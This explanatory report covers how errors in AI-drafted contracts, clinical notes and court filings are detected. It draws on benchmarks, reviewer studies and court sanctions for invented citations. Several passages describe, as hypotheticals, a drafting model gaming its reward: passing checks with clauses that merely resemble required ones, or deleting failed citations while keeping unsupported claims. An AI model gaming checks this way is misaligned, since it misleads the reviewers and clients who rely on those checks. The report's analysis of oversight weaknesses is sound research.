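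A program can confirm that a software contract caps the supplier's liability at the fees paid in the past year. The wording may still be defective, because the law can require exceptions. English law, for example, does not let a business limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The cap might also conflict with another clause that promises unlimited compensation for data breaches. And if the drafting lawyer acts for the customer, the contract may be better without a cap.

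*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) proposes scoring such clauses on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, completeness and allocation of risk. It covers 22 types of clause and 34 kinds of failure. The scoring is designed so that high marks elsewhere cannot offset a critical defect. This makes it similar to a gate, although someone still has to recognise the defect.

### Finding clauses in contracts

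The standard data for testing clause detection is the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD). Trained law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked 41 types of clause in real commercial contracts. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models on CUAD's test set of 102 contracts. Each model had to quote the relevant clause or answer that there was none. About 70% of the questions had no matching clause.

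The benchmark reports F1 and F2, a variant that gives recall more weight. The last column is a rough estimate of how often each model quoted a clause when the contract had none. It is derived from these scores and the share of questions that have a matching clause, and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | F1 | Answered "none" when the clause was there | Quoted a clause when there was none (estimate) |
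|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 7.1% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 1.1% | 48% |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 0.540 | 11.0% | 14% |

When a model is used to check for required clauses, the last column is its rate of false passes. Gemini almost never overlooked a clause that was present, but when a clause was missing, it accepted other text in its place nearly half the time. A drafting model trained with such a check as a reward would get credit for clauses that only resemble the required ones.

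F1 understates how well the models detected clauses, because a quotation that left out part of the marked clause counted as a miss. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. CUAD marks only where clauses are, so the scores don't measure whether a clause would protect the client.

*CareTransition-Audit* (2026) ran a similar test on 50 discharge summaries, using a checklist of 46 questions about completeness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched a clinician's answers 80.4% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 81.4%. After correction for chance, agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only one clinician answered the questions, so the study can't show how often two clinicians would have agreed.

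### Why missing text is harder to check

To check whether a statement was invented, a judge can search the source for support. An omission leaves nothing in the draft to check, so the judge has to read the source, decide which facts matter and look for each one in the draft. For a contract there may not even be a source, because a missing clause might concern a problem that neither party has mentioned.

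*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that language models struggle to identify missing content even when they don't have to judge whether it is important. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both versions and asked what was missing. The best average F1 was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on code. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

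Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. But placeholders don't help check a draft, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

A simple file-comparison program would have found every missing line, so a law firm that drafts from a template can detect deleted clauses without a language model. It needs one only when the wording has changed or no template exists.

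Later models may not have solved the problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models found them only 10 to 15% of the time, even though they readily suggested additions to lists that were already complete. A frontier model proposed more additions than smaller models but was no better at finding the missing answers.

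### How often clinical notes omit facts

Measured omission rates vary widely because studies count different things. In three audits that Fox and colleagues review, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in machine-written notes. They also describe a study by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors checked 12,999 note sentences and found unsupported content in 1.47% of them. The notes left out something from 3.45% of the transcript sentences. A review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the doctors judged 44% of the unsupported content significant.

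Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. Two language models then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes. Omissions made up 23.1% of the surviving errors, a far smaller share than in the earlier audits. They appeared in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians reviewed 356 of their notes.

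The standard of review can explain much of the variation. On a sample of the suspected errors, the same model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. An omission rate is hard to interpret without the rule for deciding which facts a note may leave out.

### Detecting omissions in clinical notes

A second paper by the same team, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tests whether LLM judges can find omissions. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest. They built the answer key from the transcripts because every clinician-written reference note they audited had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript.

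Eight versions of a judge scored both notes in each pair. They gave the faulty note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%. More votes, different wording and automatic prompt optimisation made little difference.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. Jhaveri and colleagues compute claim recall in much the same way. The table shows how often each method flagged a single note without seeing the note it was paired with.

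| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge, scoring from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Whole-note judge, answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps to list facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

By Gupta and Joshi's rule, if the errors were random, the difference between the two columns would be the share of the training signal that remains. That share is about 2% for the best whole-note judge and 31% for the single prompt that lists and checks facts. Even that prompt misses most omissions. If 15 of 100 notes had an omission, it would flag about six of them, along with five complete notes. A clinician who read only the flagged notes would miss the other nine with omissions.

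The whole-note judges ran without extended reasoning and gave short answers, to match a realistic budget. A Gemini judge, which could not run without reasoning, flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones, so the near-chance results may not hold for every model. The researchers chose the flagging rules for the two listing methods after seeing the data, and the thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial products. The researchers' company also runs LLM judges of this kind.

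The list of facts must be limited because no ordinary note includes everything. A simpler version that listed about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. Deciding which facts to leave off is also difficult. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same facts without written criteria, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.177. A different pair of models with written criteria reached 0.662.

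Neither listing method reliably caught facts that were missing from their proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might mention a penicillin allergy in the plan but omit it from the allergy list. A doctor who reads only that list will miss the allergy, even though a judge that searches the whole note will find it.

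## How well lawyers and clinicians catch errors in machine drafts

Errors that automatic checks miss reach a lawyer or clinician, who usually doesn't know whether the draft contains errors or where they are. Researchers plant errors in drafts to measure how often these readers notice them.

### Physicians replying to patients

The most direct test is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, in which doctors used software-drafted replies to answer messages from patients on online portals. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary-care physicians reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two overlooked emergencies. One missed signs of a possible blood clot, and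 the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. Only one physician addressed all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

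These figures imply that for each error, at least four physicians edited the reply but left the error in. An edit log is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft.

The study used only four errors, so its average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Because every physician worked from drafts, the results can't show how many would have given outdated vaccination advice without a draft.

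In their paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors. The LLM judges were much worse at catching omissions than at catching added or altered content. The results the paper collects from other studies vary widely with the task.

| Reviewers | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians | Decide whether a clinical text contains an error | 81% and 69% of decisions correct |
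| Three clinicians | Find important facts missing from a summary, with the source at hand | 50.4% found |
| Twelve radiologists | Notice missing words that the rest of the report gives away | 42% to 92% found, 61.8% on average |

Reviewers seem to catch more errors when finding them is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In reports with none, they logged three errors in 32 readings. Some logged errors may not have been the planted ones, but the totals are far closer to complete than those for portal messages. The physicians in the portal study had to answer patients, and 14 of their 18 drafts had no planted error. The two studies differ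 in so many ways that this explanation is only a guess.

### Law students and court review

The main randomised trials of AI-assisted legal work used law students and measured speed and quality more than error detection. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz), found that GPT-4 made students consistently faster but improved their analysis only slightly and unevenly.

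A later trial by Schwarcz and colleagues also looked at hallucinations. Students completed six tasks using Vincent AI (which retrieves legal sources), the reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. AI World (2026) reports that work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The students evidently missed some of these when reviewing their work, but the summary doesn't include how many they removed, so their detection rate can't be calculated from it.

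In a newer trial, about 100 upper-level students at the University of Minnesota wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that weaker memos often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Students whose memos got worse had accepted changes that were worse than their own text. They had only 20 minutes to revise, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, so the result may apply more to hurried review than to review in general.

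None of these trials shows how often a practising lawyer would notice a planted error in a motion. Some evidence comes from courts, though it concerns ordinary filings. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined debt-collection cases that a court had decided against defendants who never responded. Four cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a complaint filed after the limitation period or missing documentary evidence. The paper estimates that this one court may issue many hundreds of erroneous judgments a year. The court's task was to apply a known list of statutory requirements, which is more structured than judging an argument.

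### How far experts agree

Experts agree least when they rate a whole document. In their audit of three note-writing products, Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency-department notes on a standard quality scale. The correlation between the two scores was 0.07, so one rater's score barely helped predict the other's.

Clinicians still disagree when asked about specific errors. In another study that Fox and colleagues describe, ten clinicians decided whether an automated judge's flags were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a software vendor's comparison, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged trivial ones.

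Reviewers can also disagree about how severe an error is. The *RadMatch* researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, yet the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. Written criteria seem to help. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, an outside clinician's severity grades matched those assigned under the study's rubric in 9 of 12 cases and were one grade off in the other three.

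Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *CARE* that whether a tool meets a safety target can depend on which clinician labels the errors. CARE flags possible errors in medical summaries, and its omission threshold is meant to leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged in an average document. On doctor-patient conversations, it met that target by one clinician's labels, with 6.7% unflagged, but missed it by another's, with 21.0% unflagged.

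There is little comparable legal data. The analysts in Verma's citation test usually agreed with the labels on whether a page supported a statement, but whole documents are harder to judge. A speaker in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* points out that even academics don't agree on what makes a good contract, including which risks it should address and how it should shift them.

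### What a preference model learns from these reviewers

Disagreement limits how well a preference model can predict experts' choices. Suppose a share q of experts would prefer draft A to draft B. Two experts chosen at random then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If 70% of experts prefer draft A to draft B, two randomly chosen experts agree 58% of the time. A perfect preference model would predict A and match a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time, the best possible without knowing who the expert is. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would score A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If 95% of experts preferred A, the gap would be 2.94 points. Qualities that experts dispute therefore have less influence on the reward. Collecting more choices would measure the 70% more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the majority is right.

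Errors that reviewers overlook are a more serious problem. Suppose reply A reads better than reply B but contains a dangerous error. A reviewer notices the error with probability d and then always picks B. A reviewer who doesn't notice picks A 70% of the time. The share of comparisons that A wins is

0.7 · (1 − d)

If reviewers catch a third of such errors, reply A wins 47% of the time, and the preference model scores it only 0.13 points below the safe reply. If they catch a quarter, A wins 52.5% of the time and scores 0.10 points above the safe reply. The two replies win equally often when reviewers catch about 29% of the errors, which is within the range of detection rates for the portal messages. A preference model trained on choices like these could learn to barely penalize a dangerous error, or to slightly reward it.

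Those detection rates come from physicians reading one draft at a time. Comparing two drafts might make an error easier to see, because they would differ where the error occurs.

Adding more reviewers to a preference vote would not solve the problem of missed errors. If each reviewer has a one-in-four chance of catching a dangerous error, and those who miss it prefer the dangerous reply 70% of the time, a majority of 101 independent reviewers would pick that reply about 69% of the time. It would be better to ask reviewers to report errors separately from their preferences and to investigate every report. Three independent reviewers who each catch a quarter of errors would together catch about 58% (1 − 0.75³). False reports would also add up, and the gain would be smaller if reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

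### Source links

A drafting tool can link each statement to its source so the reviewer can check it quickly. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use such links. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether each source supported it. Finally, they could change their own answer.

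Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
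| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they judged the sources unsupportive, but about two-thirds abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one. The equivalent in a motion would be a real case on the right topic that doesn't support the sentence citing it. LLM judges also tend to accept these citations, so the errors the automatic check misses may be the ones a linked source makes most convincing.

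The lower row is based on only 48 decisions. The experiment also didn't control which answers seemed supported, and convincing sources may have come with the harder questions. Since every physician saw sources, the experiment can't show whether providing links is better than providing none.

### Labels, explanations and silence

Labelling a draft as machine-written may do little by itself to help reviewers catch errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

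Expertise gives partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. The same paper describes a mammography study in which 27 radiologists read 40 cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Explanations do not reliably expose a bad suggestion either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. These studies concern diagnosis, where clinicians review a suggestion rather than a document.

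Personally encountering an error might prompt people to check drafts more than a general warning does. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. But students who check more are also more likely to find fabrications, and the survey did not measure whether their checks caught errors.

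None of these experiments marked part of a draft as "verified". The closest evidence is on what clinicians do when a system withholds a prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomised 259 clinicians making treatment decisions, 125 to a system that showed its wrong predictions and 134 to one that withheld them. Seeing wrong predictions increased both unnecessary and missed treatment. Withholding them brought unnecessary treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed needed treatment more often than they did alone. This held for clinicians who had not used AI in practice before, but not for those who had.

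Perhaps the clinicians assumed that nothing was wrong when nothing was flagged. If reviewers of drafts do the same, they may read unflagged passages less carefully, and a "verified" mark could make them less careful still. If the mark names the check, such as "case found in CourtListener", the lawyer can at least see that nobody has checked what the case says.

### The time review takes

Reading and correcting a draft can use up the time the draft saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at a New York health system replied about 20 seconds faster with a draft. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 professionals there, found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that got no response.

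About 20 of every 100 messages get a reply. Even if a draft saved 20 seconds on each reply, or 400 seconds in total, spending five seconds on each of the 80 unneeded drafts would cancel out the savings.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. It also reports that many clinicians felt less burdened, although measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes extra editing to errors and unnecessary details. In a trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians using GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. A developer who measures only speed could therefore mistake careless review for an efficient tool.

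Software can save time by directing readers to part of the source. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students a task based on legal complaints, and AI-generated highlighting in the complaints cut the time they needed by 30%. Citation-check flags can add time instead, because a lawyer has to look at each flagged passage. The GPT-5 checker that Liu and colleagues tested flagged more sound passages than faulty ones.

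### Whether an unreliable reviewer is a safeguard

Even if physicians miss two-thirds of the errors in a draft, their review is useful because it removes the other third. It becomes dangerous when a developer or employer relies on it in place of other checks. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, an automatic check catches 80, and a reviewer catches a third of the remaining 20. About 13 errors get through. If the firm drops the automatic check because a person reads everything anyway, about 67 errors get through.

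Defenders of expert review can reply that an instruction to "review this draft" is too vague, and that people do better with a specific question. CARE is a test of this. It scores how well the source supports each sentence in the summary and flags any sentence that scores at or below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developers try values on n documents with known errors and count the documents, k, in which an unsupported sentence escapes the flags. They pick the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

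(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 86 documents, k can be at most 12. If new documents resemble the old ones, the chance that one contains an unflagged unsupported sentence is then at most 15%. A second procedure flags source sentences that seem important but missing from the summary. GPT-5 supplied the "known" errors for both procedures, so the guarantee depends on how accurate its labels are.

Three clinicians then reviewed summaries in 75 sessions, 37 with flags and 38 without, highlighting important facts that the summary had left out.

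| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% figure includes every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed with the flag or acted on it. The rise in the clinicians' own highlights was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They may have seen no need to highlight what the software had already marked, but the study did not record whether they accepted or rejected each flag.

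The edited summaries are a better test of whether the flags helped, and they showed little difference. An automated review found that omissions fell by similar amounts with and without flags, and clinicians corrected unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not CARE had flagged them. No clinician scored the final versions. The flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no clear evidence that they led to better documents.

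One reason may be that the questions were still too broad. To meet its target, CARE had to flag 29% of the sentences in the doctor-patient conversations and 62% of those in the hospital records, so it saved clinicians little searching in the records.

One risk of narrower questions is that a reviewer may simply agree with them. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one of the researchers, a physician, judged 30 alleged errors, each shown with the full note and transcript, and considered 29 genuine, including all nine that the study's stricter panel had rejected. Those nine may well have been real faults that the panel thought too minor to count, but with so few rejections we can't tell how well the physician would recognise a false alarm. A hospital or law firm could test its own reviewers by adding known errors and deliberately mistaken flags to their ordinary work and counting how many of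 each they judge correctly.

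## Errors recorded in practice and the rules on who must check

Outside experiments, errors in finished documents usually come to light because someone has a reason to look for them. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check court filings, and judges publish the errors they find. Few people have a similar reason to check routine clinical notes, so the public record of errors in signed documents comes mainly from law.

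### The count of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began compiling a database in 2025 of court decisions about material that AI had invented. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. As an exception, it also includes some decisions where the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI. The database doesn't try to cover all fake citations.

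Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in a copy of the database from 12 October 2026. Most of them, 885 (59%), concerned people representing themselves, while 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. The entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Many courts only gave a warning, and just 116 of the 587 entries involving a lawyer recorded a professional sanction.

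The database can't show which drafting tools are safest. Only 117 of those 587 entries name a tool. About half of the 117 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, but nobody knows how many filings each tool helped to write without incident.

A separate count for the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October 2026.

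Charlotin's worldwide figures seem to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may only reflect delay. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases were dated to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were probably older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. Courts also take time to rule. One decision from February 2026 concerned a brief from the previous June.

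Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered. That may be right, but the database is weak evidence for it, because the share of faulty filings that courts catch is unknown. The 2,334 decisions would correspond to roughly 4,700 faulty filings if courts caught half of them, and to over 230,000 if they caught one in a hundred. The number of filings that used AI is also unknown, so even an exact count of the faulty ones wouldn't give an error rate.

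Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports the company LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 documented errors. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Simple automatic checks could have caught about three-quarters of these errors, since a lookup can find invented citations and a text search can find false quotations. The true share is probably lower, because an invented case is the easiest error for an opponent to notice. A search for it returns nothing, whereas a misdescribed case looks normal until someone reads it.

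### Invented cases in the English High Court

The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two sets of filings. In the first, a barrister drafted a claim for a man who wanted the council to house him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness application. Five of the cases she cited do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the citation number of a real High Court case about a charity's business rates. A program that looked up only the number would have accepted this citation, while one that also compared the names would have rejected it.

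The draft also misstated the law by writing that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, when the statute's wording is that the council "may" do so. No citation lookup would catch this, because the statute and the section number are both real. A lawyer, or an LLM judge given the statute's text, would have to compare the claim with the wording.

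The council's solicitor discovered the problem when he couldn't find the cases. In their reply, the claimant's lawyers referred to "cosmetic errors" and offered no copies. The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court later referred the barrister and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. It found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training.

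She denied using AI to prepare the claim. The court thought that either she had used it and was not telling the truth, or she had deliberately included fake citations. It did not decide which, so the use of AI is unconfirmed even in this leading case on AI errors.

In the second set of filings, a businessman claiming £89.4 million had used AI tools, among other sources, to research the law, and his solicitor relied on the research without checking it. A court assistant listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge handling the application. An existence check would have caught those 18 and passed the other 27, many of which did not contain the quoted words, did not support the argument or had nothing to do with the subject. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and called it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client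 for legal research.

### Real cases with false quotations

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit criminal appeal about the length of a prison sentence, shows how little checking that citations exist can achieve when they are all real. The defendant's court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's publisher, and then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

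They found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them. Searching each source for the quoted words would have exposed all three. The brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one. It cited a second case, *United States v. Anthony*, as rejecting a longer sentence because the defendant had not directed anyone. That defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor, and the court had ruled for him on how to count the people involved.

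The error in *Anthony* would probably be harder for an LLM judge to catch than the one in *Washington*. The outcome of *Washington* is a single fact that the opinion states directly. In *Anthony*, the brief gives the correct outcome but the wrong reason, so the LLM judge has to follow the argument. LLM judges often missed a similar error in Verma's tests, where citations pointed to the wrong page of the right case.

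The lawyer had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice and admitted the errors promptly. The court still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the chief judge for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, so the defendant had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

People without lawyers make similar errors. The High Court describes a tax appeal, *Zzaman*, in which a man used AI to write his arguments. The tribunal found that the cases he cited were genuine but that none supported his points. If a drafting model's reward for citations depended only on whether the cited cases exist, his document would have received the full reward for them.

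### Checking AI with more AI

In several cases, the lawyer used another AI tool to check the work. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute in New York, Judge Failla describes a lawyer who filed false citations three times over about seven weeks. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in his first brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When a lawyer for another defendant pointed out the errors, he replied that his tools "did not flag the inaccuracies".

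A checker that accepted any close match on the name might have accepted the wrong citation in his third filing. The filing cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC, 908 F.3d 49", but page 49 of that volume falls in the middle of an unrelated criminal appeal. He meant a New York decision whose first party is also called Himmelstein. He defended the citation with a screenshot of search results that included a third case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist.*, which has a different number and concerns credit reporting.

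Judge Failla struck out the filings and entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a ruling on its defence. In October 2026 she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors.

An earlier New York case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), is the clearest example of this mistake. When the court demanded copies of the cases cited in a brief, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases it had invented, and filed the result. The model that made the errors was also the only check on them. Three rounds of AI review are less circular, but they add little if every round misses the same errors. A single search of a case-law database would have been better evidence than any number of such rounds.

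Removing the citations that fail a check does not always correct a filing. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case the High Court summarises, a judge questioned two citations. The lawyers removed them and filed a revised brief that still contained about six AI errors. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the judge refused to treat this as a correction and called it a coverup. The recorded penalties and fees came to $110,204.38, the highest figure for any US lawyer in the database.

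The Oregon ruling shows why automatic rewriting has to repeat the check for unsupported legal statements after every correction. If a draft goes back to the model because a citation failed, the model can pass the next check by deleting the citation and keeping the sentence. Without the repeated check, the errors will only become harder to see.

### Clinical tools in use

Researchers who audit clinical tools choose a set of notes and examine all of them, so they can calculate an error rate, which the court record doesn't allow. But Fox and colleagues, for example, generated the notes for their study, so their error rate describes drafts, while every entry in Charlotin's database concerns something a person submitted to a court.

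To learn how often errors reach a patient's record, researchers would need to compare each draft with the version the clinician signed and with a recording of the visit. The signed version shows what the clinician changed in the draft, but researchers need the recording to find errors the clinician missed. Hospitals that delete recordings soon after a visit, perhaps for good privacy reasons, lose the evidence needed for this comparison.

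Harm from clinical errors can also take a long time to appear. An invented case is usually discoverable on the day of filing, but an allergy missing from a discharge summary may matter only when another doctor prescribes the drug a year later, and by then nobody may connect the reaction with the software. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for clinical tools than for legal ones.

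### What developers disclose

Charlotin has compared legal software vendors' past and present marketing claims about invented citations. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), he found that the main vendors were somewhat more cautious than others, but most overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly. Charlotin has developed his own citation checker, so he has an interest in the subject.

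These claims concern the finished answers, not the training. A vendor can truthfully advertise "verified citations" if its software looks up each citation after the model has written the draft. A law firm cannot tell from that claim whether the same lookup was part of the reward, how much weight it had relative to preference scores, or whether the vendor treats lawyers' edits as evidence of what they prefer. If a lawyer overlooks a false quotation while editing, a model trained on that edit would learn that the quotation was acceptable.

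Court rulings don't provide the missing information. The opinion in *Farris* identifies the product but doesn't explain how it produced quotations that appear in no source. The fault might lie in the model's training, in the search that supplied its sources, or in a release check that covered case names but not quotations.

Staff at Oracle Health and Abridge helped publish the rewards used in the clinical-note experiments described earlier, including the formulas and the judges. But those papers report experiments on small open models, so they don't show how either company trains the products it sells. Buyers who want to know would have to ask the vendor which checks it used in training, which it kept for release, and what it learns from their corrections.

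### The duty on US lawyers

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, a lawyer who signs or files a document in a US federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a reasonable case for changing it. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The same rule applies to people who represent themselves.

Judges in New York have read the duty strictly, although the phrase might seem to leave room for a reliable automatic check. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to find cases and not confirming them. In October 2026 Judge Margo Brodie held that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" their authorities. On this view, a lookup can't replace any part of the duty, because a lawyer who has read the case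 already knows that it exists. The lookup can still help find bad citations before the lawyer spends time on them.

The invented citation in *Mercante* consisted of a case name and a Westlaw number, so a checker built on a free database could only have reported that it found no match. Someone with access to Westlaw would have had to check whether the case existed.

Judge Brodie found a violation but imposed no sanction, as Rule 11 allows. The magistrate judge had already warned the lawyer about future errors. The outcome in *Flycatcher* was much harsher, but the lawyer there had ignored repeated warnings and the judge found that he had acted in bad faith. A lawyer's response to an error affects the penalty, but not who was responsible for finding the error.

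A lawyer also cannot pass the duty to check to someone else. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a lawyer who let other people file papers under his electronic credentials, including some he had neither written nor reviewed. One filing still contained a chatbot's offer of a "more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated this as evidence that he had abandoned duties he could not delegate. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit criticised the lawyer for relying on staff to supervise the AI's work. It held that the duty to verify citations and propositions applies "no matter the tools attorneys use".

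The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which gives ethical guidance but doesn't bind courts, is more flexible about the amount of checking. This "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large number of contracts may not need to reread every one if they have tested the tool by hand on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

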